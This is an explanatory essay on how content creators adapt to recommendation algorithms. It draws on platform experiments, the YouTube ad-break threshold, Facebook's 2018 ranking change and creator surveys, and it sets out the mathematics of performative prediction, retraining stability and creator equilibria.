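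Giving small creators much more exposure seems to make them produce only slightly more videos. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed two experiments that an Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. In one, the platform boosted a random group of creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, a category that includes about 99% of its creators. The boosted creators got about 3.7 times as much exposure as the control group but made only 5.87% more videos, with no measured loss of quality. They also commented more on their own videos, possibly to help viewers or to raise the comment count.

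The other experiment suggests that viewers don't necessarily want the extra videos. For a random group of viewers, the platform stopped recommending half of small creators' videos, and the group's average watch time rose by 0.33%. The increase came from less active viewers. Active viewers watched less, which Hu and colleagues attribute to these viewers' greater liking for variety. Removing the videos to raise average watch time would therefore make recommendations worse for active viewers.

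Creators can also make more because the work has become easier, even if the ranking hasn't changed. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese video platform that gave creators in its local-life channel a tool for making videos with AI. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used it, and AI-made videos made up about 30% of the total. The researchers matched 2,497 creators who had adopted the tool with similar creators who hadn't. Over two months, the adopters typically made about four more videos each, but the two groups received about the same total number of views.

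Creators who adopted AI made up for each video's weaker performance by posting more videos. In matched comparisons, the share of viewings long enough for the platform to count was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI-made videos, and the share of complete viewings was 2.7 points lower. If a creator's videos each get half as many views but take a quarter of the effort, making twice as many brings the same total views for half the effort. Ranking each video fairly on its own does not prevent this.

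The recommender typically showed an AI-made video 59 fewer times in its first 31 days than a matched video made by a person. When the supply of AI-made videos rose, the exposure of new ones tended to fall afterwards. Engagement per viewing across the channel held steady as the supply grew. Shi and colleagues, several of whom work for Kuaishou, conclude that the recommender limited the effects of the growing supply. The data are observational, though, and later AI-made videos may have been worse than earlier ones. In that case, their exposure would have fallen even if the recommender did not respond to how many there were.

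### When a longer video is gaming

Gaming is easy to recognise when a creator asks a question just to collect replies, but harder when a creator makes a video longer. Suppose Pavel's eight-minute video holds the average viewer for 4.8 minutes, or 60% of its length. He recuts it to eleven minutes, and the average viewer now watches 5.5 minutes, or 50%. A recommender that rewards watch time will rank the new cut higher, while one that rewards the share watched will rank the old cut higher.

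Whether Pavel has gamed the ranking depends on what he did with the extra three minutes. If he shows how to restore a blade that a cheap sharpener has damaged, he has made a more useful video. If he just moves the sharpener's name from minute two to minute ten, viewers spend longer learning the same thing. Watch time is 5.5 minutes in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Pavel's motive doesn't settle the question either, because a repair lesson helps viewers even if he added it only to raise his score. The answer can also vary by viewer, since a slow explanation may help a beginner but waste a professional cook's time.

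To find out, the platform would need a measure of value that isn't part of the score. It could show each cut to a random half of the audience and ask viewers the next day whether the video had been worth their time. Comparing Pavel's long videos with his short ones wouldn't be enough, because they may be about different things.

YouTube once allowed only one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes, but as many as the creator liked in longer ones. This gave creators a strong reason, unrelated to ranking, to stretch their videos to ten minutes. Few creators knew about the option until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool that made it easy to see. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the launch to study over 15,000 German channels and more than a million of their videos. In the working-paper version, Kerkhof (2021) shows that for channels whose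 videos had typically run a little under ten minutes, video lengths were spread smoothly around the threshold before the launch and bunched just past it afterwards.

Kerkhof compared channels by how close their typical video had been to ten minutes before their creators were likely to know the rule. A nine-minute video is easier to stretch past ten minutes than a four-minute one, so creators near the threshold were more likely to gain the option of extra ad breaks, for reasons that had little to do with how much they cared about money. Comparing the channels that lengthened their videos with those that didn't would be misleading, since creators who care more about money may also choose different topics.

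Gaining that option made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to produce mainstream videos, a drop of roughly half from the starting rate. A video counted as mainstream if it had a keyword among the 1% that drew the most views in its category that month. Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers annoyed by the advertising breaks in a mainstream video can easily find a similar one, but have fewer alternatives in a niche. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had the most advertising money to gain.

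Kerkhof contrasts this with an earlier study of a Chinese blogging platform, where bloggers who received a share of advertising revenue moved towards popular topics. The advertisements there were unobtrusive, so bloggers had no reason to fear driving readers away. In both cases creators wanted more advertising income, but they changed their work in opposite directions because their audiences responded differently to the advertisements.

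Part of the shift may come from video length rather than advertising. Creators could get the extra breaks only by making longer videos, and some niche subjects may fill eleven minutes more easily than mainstream ones. The number of breaks also rose only modestly. In a random sample of 500 channels that carried advertising, videos of ten minutes or more averaged 0.86 breaks before the launch and 1.04 after it, and nearly four in five still had no more than one. But that sample wasn't limited to channels that had lengthened their videos.

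The study doesn't establish how much of the lengthening was gaming. Views rose and likes per view fell, as we would expect if creators were padding their videos. But extra breaks could annoy viewers and reduce likes even if the video itself was better, and a new subject could attract people who press like less often.

The bunching of videos just past ten minutes is good evidence that creators plan around a platform's rules. When a creator first stretches a video to fit in a second ad break, that break hasn't yet earned them anything. A ranking that favoured watch time wouldn't explain the bunching, because it would give creators no special reason to stop just past ten minutes. But the rule was about pay, and anyone could read it and know exactly what a longer video would bring, whereas most creators know far less about how a recommender ranks their work.

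### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz describe the point system behind the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report that draws on internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's well-being, but the documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and other engagement.

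That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

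Political parties told Facebook similar things. An internal report from April 2019 describes a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

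This is unusually direct testimony that creators changed the kind of thing they made, but it is only testimony, and some of it comes from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reason to want the ranking change reversed. The Polish party estimated its own figures, and a party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its attacks. Politics was also changing for other reasons. According to a risk-protection firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite, insults and threats on Spanish public pages about political and social issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, a period that began before the ranking change.

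The Spanish parties described reacting to the ranking, since they learned from what had worked. Peretti's email also describes a reaction, based on BuzzFeed's numbers and on how other publishers' posts had performed. It's unclear whether the Polish party turned negative as soon as it heard about the new ranking or only after seeing its angry posts do well. Its posts from the first weeks of 2018 might show which happened. An estimate that reached Facebook's researchers more than a year later can't distinguish between the two.

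Whether the angry posts counted as gaming the ranking depends on what viewers got from them. In Facebook's summer 2018 surveys, many users felt that their feeds had got worse, but the surveys asked about whole feeds, not party posts. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. In spring 2020, the company reduced the part of the score based on predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health information. Staff later proposed extending this change. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but wouldn't launch it if it came with "a material tradeoff" in the interactions that the new ranking was meant to increase. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the newspaper that people find ways to exploit any optimisation.

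Outside researchers have looked for the change in public data. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) tracked engagement with the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. They used a statistical model to estimate when engagement had shifted, without specifying a date in advance. The model put the shift near the end of 2018, when local Republican parties began to get far more comments, shares and reactions than local Democratic ones. Kissell (2022) reports the researchers' share counts for the first six months of each year in an interview, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*.

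| Shares of local parties' Facebook posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |

On Facebook, Republican shares rose about elevenfold and Democratic shares less than fourfold, even though Democratic parties posted more often in the 2019 period. Posts on Twitter showed no such jump, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. A change in the national mood alone should have affected Twitter too, unless the two sites had very different audiences.

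But these counts measure how people responded to posts, and the parties may not have changed what they posted. If Republican posts already suited the new ranking, their shares would have risen anyway. So the study is better evidence of what Facebook rewarded than of how creators adapted.

Reuning and colleagues couldn't isolate the ranking's effect on engagement. They had no access to the algorithm, so they say only that a ranking change could have been responsible for the shift. The shift came months after Facebook announced the new ranking and close to the midterm elections of November 2018. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the explanation "implausible", Engadget reports. It said the change had reduced the amount of public content on the platform, and that the trends fitted a divisive election cycle.

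*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) points out that platforms often introduce ranking changes gradually and during major events such as elections, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the ranking change with those of the event. Facebook's formula also uses at least 10,000 data points each time it selects what to show, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Facebook could have adjusted other parts of the formula in the same months.

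A better test of the claim that parties changed their posts would compare the tone of each party's Facebook and Twitter posts, week by week through 2018. An election would affect both, but a response to Facebook's ranking should appear mainly on Facebook, provided the party wrote separate posts for the two sites. If the tone on the two sites diverged within days of the January announcement, before the new ranking had much effect on which posts did well, that would suggest parties were anticipating the new ranking.

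### What creators believe the ranking rewards

The bunching at ten minutes is the clearest sign of anticipation among creators so far, but those creators were responding to a rule about pay. The most direct evidence about ranking comes from asking creators what they believe about it and whether they act on those beliefs.

In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed 20 creators, mainly from Instagram and YouTube, who had pinned an abusive or otherwise negative comment to the top of the comments on one of their posts. Most did it to shame the commenter or to show their followers what they put up with. But some thought recommendation algorithms "love" negative comments and hoped a fight in the comments would bring in more viewers. One participant waited to see which rude comment got the most likes, then pinned it so that people would keep seeing it.

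Those creators were acting in anticipation, though Shim and Jhaver warn that the belief may be wrong. The participants can't tell how the same post would have done without the pinned abuse. One credited the pinned comments with helping a video go viral, but the video criticized men who deny women's abilities and might have started an argument anyway. People also tend to explain a success after the fact, and a creator who pinned a comment after noticing that an earlier angry thread had done well would have been partly reacting rather than anticipating. The researchers chose people who had already pinned negative comments, so the interviews show that some creators think this way but not how many.

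A creator who pins an insulting comment can also mislead the recommender. Followers comment to defend the creator, and a model trained on comments will learn that the post attracts interest. Some of those followers may value the chance to stand up for someone, though, so the tactic isn't only a way to game the ranking.

A larger survey gives reason to doubt that such beliefs drive much behaviour. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 creators to imagine a post with about 100 comments, about ten of which subtly belittled part of their identity, such as their race or gender. Among other questions, the creators rated how much each of three responses would help the post with recommendation algorithms, on a scale from 1 to 7. Replying scored highest, at 4.58, compared with 4.23 for ignoring the comments and 4.05 for deleting them. On average, the creators also thought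 that getting such comments would slightly increase a post's promotion.

But creators who saw a larger algorithmic benefit in a response weren't significantly more willing to choose it. Their willingness depended mainly on whether they expected the response to protect them emotionally and make them look good to their audience. The estimated effect of the algorithmic belief was almost exactly zero for deleting and ignoring. For replying, it was positive but not significant (p = 0.085). Given the margin of error, a creator who rated the algorithmic benefit of replying one point higher might be up to about a quarter of a point more willing to reply.

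The scenario was hypothetical, and creators may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they would reply to a hateful comment to gain reach. Replying to such comments is also unusually unpleasant, so a creator might reasonably give up some reach to avoid it, but follow their beliefs about the ranking much more closely when choosing a title or a video's length. Still, most of these creators saw some advantage in replying but cared more about other considerations, which suggests that a platform shouldn't infer what creators will do from what they believe about its algorithm.

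## When retraining settles, and whether it settles on the best policy

When creators pad their videos to suit a ranking, they change the data the platform next retrains on. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this loop the mathematical form that most later work uses. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Their main tool is the distribution map D, which assigns to each policy θ the data D(θ) that people produce while that policy is in force. A platform sees this data only for the policies it has deployed.

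With θ as the current policy, the retraining rule is

θ(next) = the policy θ′ with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

Loss is what the platform wants to minimise, such as prediction error or the negative of some value it wants to maximise. A policy is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because no alternative has a lower loss on the data that the stable policy produces. The best policy is the one with the lowest loss when each policy is judged on the data it would itself produce, including how people would respond to the change.

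### A platform with one weight to set

Imagine a platform that has to decide how much to promote videos longer than ten minutes. It sets a single promotion weight, w. Each unit of promotion earns a payoff of a + bw, where a is what the format would earn if creators didn't respond to promotion, and b is how much the payoff changes for each unit of promotion. If creators pad their videos as promotion rises, b is negative. If promotion attracts people who make good long videos, b is positive. Promoting long videos also crowds out other videos, at a cost of w²/2. The net value is therefore

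V(w) = (a + bw)w − w²/2.

At each retraining, the platform measures the current payoff per unit and treats it as a fixed property of long videos. If the payoff is p, the weight that maximises pw − w²/2 is w = p. The retraining rule is therefore

w(next) = a + bw.

Setting w(next) equal to w gives the stable point, a/(1 − b). To find the best point, we set the slope of V to zero, which gives a/(1 − 2b) as long as b is below 1/2. (With a positive and b at 1/2 or more, the value keeps rising with promotion, so the best weight is whatever ceiling the platform imposes.)

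Let a = 1 and b = −0.5, so that creators pad. Retraining settles at a weight of 0.67, where the net value is 0.222. The best weight is 0.5, where the net value is 0.25. Retraining promotes the format too much because it doesn't account for how creators would respond to a lower weight. If the platform lowered the weight to 0.5, creators would pad less, and each remaining unit of promotion would yield 0.75 instead of 0.67.

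A platform that started at the best weight, 0.5, wouldn't stay there. It would measure a payoff of 0.75, raise the weight to 0.75 and forecast a net value of 0.281, but once creators had responded, the net value would be 0.188.

Perdomo and colleagues derive formulas of the same form for predicting the toss of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the prediction and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the best point is μ/(1 − 2ε).

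### When the swings die out

In the promotion example, each round of retraining multiplies the weight's distance from the stable point by b. If b is negative, the weight also moves to the other side of the stable point each round. The table shows what happens with a = 1.

| b | Weight in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40, 1.10, 1.28, 1.32, 1.33 | rises smoothly to 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | swings halve each round, settles at 0.67 |
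| −1 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | alternates for ever |
| −1.2 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.38, 0.55, 0.34 | swings keep growing |

In the last row, the swings grow until they hit a limit. If the weight can't go below zero, the platform ends up alternating between weights of 0 and 1, and its net value averages −0.35. Holding the weight at the stable point, 0.45, would have given a net value of 0.10.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

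ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the farthest the data can move when the policy moves by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, is how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from the point where the loss is lowest. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the policy changes by one unit. The condition requires people's response to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss. When it holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ. In the promotion example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

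Curvature limits how strongly the platform reacts to what it measures. If the crowding penalty were w² instead of w²/2, the platform would set its next weight to half the measured payoff. With b = −1.2, creators would respond as strongly as before, but the multiplier would be −0.6, so the swings would die out.

Without a crowding cost, even a tiny response can prevent convergence, because the platform promotes the format as much as it can if the payoff is positive and not at all if the payoff is negative. Suppose the maximum weight is 1 and the payoff is 0.01 − 0.02w. At a weight of 0 the payoff is positive, so the platform raises the weight to 1. The payoff is then negative, so the platform lowers the weight back to 0. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem requires a curved loss, and they show that it also fails if either of its other two assumptions is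 dropped.

Sudden responses cause a different problem. Suppose long videos earn 1 per unit until the weight passes 0.5, when padding becomes worthwhile and the return drops to 0. The platform then alternates between weights of 0 and 1, and no single weight is stable. Such jumps occur in practice. YouTube videos bunched just past ten minutes in response to a threshold, although that threshold was in the advertising rules. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cut-off below which a prediction qualifies them for extra help.

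Even when a stable point exists, it can be very hard to find if the response is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty rises abruptly around ρ = 1. Below that threshold, retraining converges quickly. Just above it, computing a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which researchers don't expect an efficient method. This is a worst-case result about policies with many parameters. In the simpler promotion example, a line of algebra gives the stable point for any b except 1.

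### Settling on a bad policy

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between the stable and best points is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. This bound is reassuring only if the response is very weak. With b = −0.5 and weights between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound is 1, which is the whole range, while the actual distance is 0.17.

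The stable point can even be the worst policy available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where retraining reliably converges to the worst policy when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The same thing happens in the promotion example if a = 0 and b = 0.75. Nobody makes good long videos until the platform promotes them, but promotion attracts people who do. Starting from a weight of 1, the platform measures a payoff of 0.75 and cuts the weight to 0.75. The payoff then falls to 0.56, so the platform cuts the weight to 0.56, and the weight keeps shrinking toward zero. The net value at zero is 0, which is lower than at any positive weight. The platform would have earned 0.25 by keeping the weight at 1.

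Each cut would be the right choice if the payoff were fixed, and after each cut the payoff is no higher than the platform assumed. A platform that checked only how well its latest model fit its latest data would find less and less error as it approached the worst outcome.

### Adding a penalty

Designers often add a penalty on large parameters or predictions, mainly to stop a model from memorising quirks of its training data. Hardt shows that it can also tame feedback. In the promotion example, suppose the platform chooses its next weight as if there were an extra cost of δw²/2. It now maximises

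pw − (1 + δ)w²/2,

so it chooses w = p/(1 + δ), and the retraining rule becomes

w(next) = (a + bw)/(1 + δ).

The multiplier is now b/(1 + δ) instead of b, and the weight settles at a/(1 + δ − b). Retraining converges for any b between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it converge however strong the response is. With b = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.8, and the swings shrink instead of growing.

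The penalty also changes where retraining settles. With b = −0.5 and δ = 0.5, the weight goes from 0.40 to 0.53, 0.49 and 0.504, and settles at 0.5, the best point. In this example, setting δ = −b always leads to the best point. When the platform raises w, the payoff changes by b on every unit already promoted, which adds bw to the slope of the true value. Retraining leaves this term out, and a penalty with δ = −b supplies it exactly.

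This result depends on the payoff being linear in w, so it is not a general theorem. If the payoff were 1 − w²/2, the extra term would be −w² and the right δ would equal the best weight, so the platform would need to know the best weight before it could set the penalty. A platform with several formats would also need a different δ for each b. And if b is positive, δ = −b is a subsidy, whereas Hardt's results cover only penalties.

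To choose δ this way, the platform has to know b. Hardt shows that two updates are enough to find it. In the row of the table for b = −0.5, the weight went from 0.40 to 0.80 and then to 0.60. The first change was +0.40 and the second −0.20, so b is −0.20/0.40 = −0.5. Then a is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 1. Hardt uses this to jump straight to the stable point, but in the promotion example the platform could just as easily jump to the best one. (If the platform was already using a penalty, the ratio gives b/(1 + δ), and it has to multiply by 1 + δ.)

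A platform that already knows how people respond may not even need two updates. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies yes-or-no predictions that change the probability of the outcome by a known linear rule. The paper shows how to use data collected before deployment to estimate a model's error after people respond to it. It also shows that no method can learn reliably from such data if people's response could take any form.

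### What the penalty does to a ranking

In Hardt's watch-time example, part of a video's watch time comes from something the model doesn't affect, such as the video's quality. Hardt calls this part the stable signal, and it corresponds to a in the promotion example. The rest comes from the prediction itself and corresponds to bw.

If b is the same for every video, retraining with a suitable penalty settles on predictions proportional to the stable signal, so they rank the videos correctly even though their values are wrong. Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality, though with a multiplier of 0.9 the errors take 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of their original size. If only the ranking matters, the platform can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after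 each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is, unless the starting point is exactly opposite to the signal.

If b varies between videos, the ranking can settle in the wrong order. Suppose tutorials have a = 1 and b = 0, while celebrity clips have a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 because prominence makes people more curious about them. Without a penalty, tutorials settle at 1 and celebrity clips at 1.6, so the clips rank higher despite having less intrinsic appeal. With δ = 2, tutorials settle at 0.33 and clips at 0.32, which is the right order. Any δ above 1.5 gives this order, but a platform that sees only the resulting watch times has no obvious way to tell when the penalty is large enough.

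### Training on every round's data

So far, the platform has trained only on data from its latest policy. If it trains on the data from every round instead, it can stop the swings without a penalty. In the promotion example, this means setting the next weight to the average of all payoffs measured so far. With b = −1.2, the weight then goes from 0.40 to 0.52, 0.448 and 0.453, and settles at 0.455. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining methods that reuse earlier rounds' data converge for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining does.

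Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result, which assumes nothing about how people respond. It applies to no-regret algorithms, whose choices do almost as well on average as any single fixed choice would have done on the same data. Fitting to all past data is one example if the loss is curved. Gradient descent, which adjusts the policy a little after each observation, is another if the steps shrink over time at the right rate and the loss is at least convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If the platform runs such an algorithm for many rounds and then chooses at random among the policies it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single policy would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

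The theorem doesn't cover retraining on the latest data alone. In the row for b = −1, the weight alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 and the net value averages 0.11. On the same measured payoffs, a fixed weight of 0.5 would have earned 0.125, so the regret from alternating never shrinks.

A stable mixture can still be much worse than the best policy, as the case with the sudden drop in payoff at 0.5 shows. If the platform fits to all past data, its weights approach 0.5, but every second weight is slightly too high, so creators keep starting and stopping their padding. The payoff keeps switching between 1 and 0 although the policy hardly changes. The average net value approaches 0.125, while a platform that held the weight at exactly 0.5 would earn 0.375. Farina and Perdomo analyse the same threshold for a forecaster scored only on squared error, for which the limit is also the best point. The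 platform's mixture is about as accurate as any policy could be, but the creators' padding removes most of the value.

The result also extends to several platforms that affect one another's data, for example because creators post the same video on all of them. An earlier guarantee required the square root of the sum of the platforms' squared ρ values to be below 1. Four platforms with ρ = 0.6 would each converge alone, but together they would fail this test because their combined value is 1.2. Farina and Perdomo require only that every platform run a no-regret algorithm.

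The main practical difficulty is the number of policies the platform has to try. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media company that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They reduce the number of deployments needed to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the acceptable shortfall from stability. They also prove that no method can do much better when that shortfall is very small. That many deployments might be practical for a score with 15 hand-set weights, like the one in X's code, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters.

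Neural networks also generally have non-convex losses, and without convexity even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo's counterexample could be adapted to a recommender that scores points for showing people something different from what they expect. If people quickly come to expect whatever it shows, it never scores, and some other choice always looks better in hindsight.

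### When people respond slowly

Perdomo and colleagues assume that people finish responding before the platform retrains, but creators may take months to change what they make. Slow responses can reduce the swings from retraining, because the platform sees only part of the effect each time and makes smaller corrections. In the promotion example with b = −1.2, if the payoff moves only halfway to its new level in each round, the multiplier becomes −0.1 after the first round and the swings nearly vanish.

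But the platform can no longer work out b from two updates. Suppose b = −0.5 and long videos have gone unpromoted for so long that their payoff is 1, so the platform sets the weight to 1. Creators have only begun to pad when it retrains, so it measures a payoff of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and 0.69 in the next round. The weight therefore goes from 0 to 1, then to 0.75 and 0.69. The first two changes give an estimate of −0.25 for b, but the second and third give +0.25, as if promotion improved long videos. A platform that trusted the later estimate would calculate a best weight of 1, where the net value eventually falls to zero.

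The effects in Pandora's advertising experiment kept growing long after the first two months, which suggests that such errors could be large. Retraining more often, as Kuaishou does with small batches, wouldn't help the platform detect a response that takes months.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem on no-regret algorithms also covers systems with memory, even if the data depend arbitrarily on every policy so far. It guarantees that the sequence of policies does nearly as well on average as any fixed policy would have done on the same data. But a fixed policy would have produced different data, and with memory the difference can build up for years. A music service that had always played more jazz might have listeners who like jazz more, and the guarantee doesn't cover how well that service would have done.

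### How the assumptions could fail

The basic theory also assumes that the response rule stays fixed, so that deploying the same policy twice produces the same data. But new tools can change the rule. If editing software made padding much easier, b might go from −0.5 to −1.2, and a platform whose retraining had always settled would start to swing. Hardt proves that retraining still converges if the signal and the response both eventually settle and the multiplier stays safely below 1 in size. While either is changing, though, the platform can no longer work out b from two updates. If a holiday raised the payoff by 0.1 just before the second update in the table's example, the platform would estimate b as −0.25.

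Retraining can also settle more easily when some of the data comes from a source that the platform's policy doesn't affect, a case Lee and Zrnic (2026) study in *Partially Performative Prediction*. If people who find long videos through search supply 40% of the data, only the other 60% responds to promotion, and a b of −1.2 acts like −0.72. Retraining then converges as long as the search data stay the same. If those data change, the stable point moves and the platform has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic show that the platform's total shortfall is limited by the total distance the stable point travels, so retraining copes with slow drift but may do badly when conditions change quickly.

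People in a trial may also respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the training sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Suppose a platform tests its promotion on established creators who use it to make better videos, with b = 0.25. Retraining settles at a weight of 1.33. If creators in general have b = −0.5, extending that weight to everyone gives a net value of −0.44.

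*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the cases whose outcomes the system observes can also mislead it and undermine the guarantee of convergence. In the promotion example with b = −1.2, the swings grow until the weight reaches zero. If the platform then shows no long videos, it can't measure their payoff. Its last estimate was negative, so it leaves the weight at zero for good. Retraining appears to have settled, although the first unit of promotion would now earn 1.

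Hardt's results depend on a part of the outcome that the policy doesn't affect, and this part need not be quality. Some videos hold attention wherever they appear in the feed because they withhold the answer until the end. That watch time counts toward the stable signal just as a good documentary's does, and retraining will rank videos by the total. The signal may not be stable either. If months of knife videos give Ruth a taste for them, the policy has changed *a* itself. The theory can treat this change as part of users' response over a longer period, but the platform can no longer regard *a* as what viewers would have wanted anyway.

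No experiment described so far measures b. The boosts to small creators' exposure, for example, led to only slightly more videos, but b depends on how much the next unit of promotion is worth, which can't be inferred from the number of videos. The promotion example also uses this one number to represent everything creators do, including how they compete with one another.

The calculations also assume that creators respond only to the current weight. If they anticipate the next one, the swings can disappear. Suppose every creator correctly forecasts the next weight and pads accordingly. The platform then measures a payoff of a + b × w(next), and the weight reaches its resting point in one round, even with b = −1.2 and no penalty.

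Creators who anticipate a penalty may instead look for ways around it. Suppose they relabel their long videos as two formats, long tutorials and long reviews, and the platform gives each its own weight, crowding cost and penalty. With b = −0.5 and δ = 0.5, the two weights together settle at 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the two formats still crowd out other videos as one format would, the net value is 0.16, below the 0.222 the platform had before it introduced the penalty. Without the penalty, the same relabeling would have raised the total weight to 1 and reduced the net value to zero. The penalty therefore still helps, but it no longer leads to the best point.

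## Equilibria among competing creators

Game theory can model how creators compete with one another, which the promotion example left out. Each creator chooses what to make, the ranking divides viewers' attention among them, and each wants as much of that attention as possible. In equilibrium, no creator can gain by being the only one to change what they make, so their content is what the ranking rewards once everyone has adapted to it. That content can be very different from what the ranking's designers wanted to reward.

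In these models, the ranking rule stays fixed while the creators adapt. Researchers use them to study whether creators settle under a given rule, rather than whether retraining brings the rule to a stable point.

An equilibrium is pure if every creator sticks to one choice, and mixed if at least one of them chooses at random among several. A mixed equilibrium can also describe a creator who divides their output among several kinds of video. If a game has no pure equilibrium, then whatever each creator makes, at least one of them could gain by making something else.

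### How spreading attention changes what creators make

A platform has to decide how to divide attention between the top-ranked item and the rest. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this decision can determine whether creators specialise.

Their model, the exposure game, covers recommenders that represent each viewer and each item as a list of numbers. The recommender scores a match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Creators choose the numbers for their own items, but within a limit that prevents any item from matching everyone perfectly. If item i has a score of sᵢ with some viewer, the chance that she sees it is

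e^(sᵢ/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all items j).

The parameter τ is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, the top-scoring item gets nearly all the attention, but when it is high, lower-scoring items also get a good deal.

Suppose half the viewers like only football, half like only morris dancing, and four creators compete for them. A pure football video scores 1 with football fans and 0 with everyone else, a morris dancing video does the reverse, and an even mixture scores 0.71 with both groups. If each viewer sees only the top-scoring item, two creators can specialise in football and two in morris dancing, and each reaches a quarter of the viewers. Nobody would see a mixture. At a temperature of 1, all four can settle on the mixture instead. Each still reaches a quarter of the viewers, and a creator who switched to pure football would reach 31% of football fans but only 14%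 of the others, or 22.5% overall. (At a temperature of 0.1, the same switch would raise the creator's share to 43%.)

Hron and colleagues prove that at a high enough temperature, it is always at least an approximate equilibrium for every creator to make whatever suits the average viewer. This is a problem for platforms, which often add randomness on purpose to learn whether viewers like items they rarely see. Such exploration can discourage niche creators rather than help them, because when the ranking hardly rewards a close match, they give up broad appeal and get little in return.

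Some exposure games have no pure equilibrium. One example has two creators and three equal groups of viewers, whose tastes point towards 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face. Each creator places one item on the clock, and each viewer sees only the item closer to her taste. If one creator chooses 12, the other can win the groups at 4 and 8 by choosing 6. Wherever one creator places an item, the other can win two of the three groups. They can't both have two thirds of the audience, so at least one can always gain by moving.

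Disallowing negative numbers in the recommender can remove the problem. A game with two creators, two numbers per item and top-item ranking then always has a pure equilibrium. An engineer might make this choice for accuracy or convenience, without thinking about creators.

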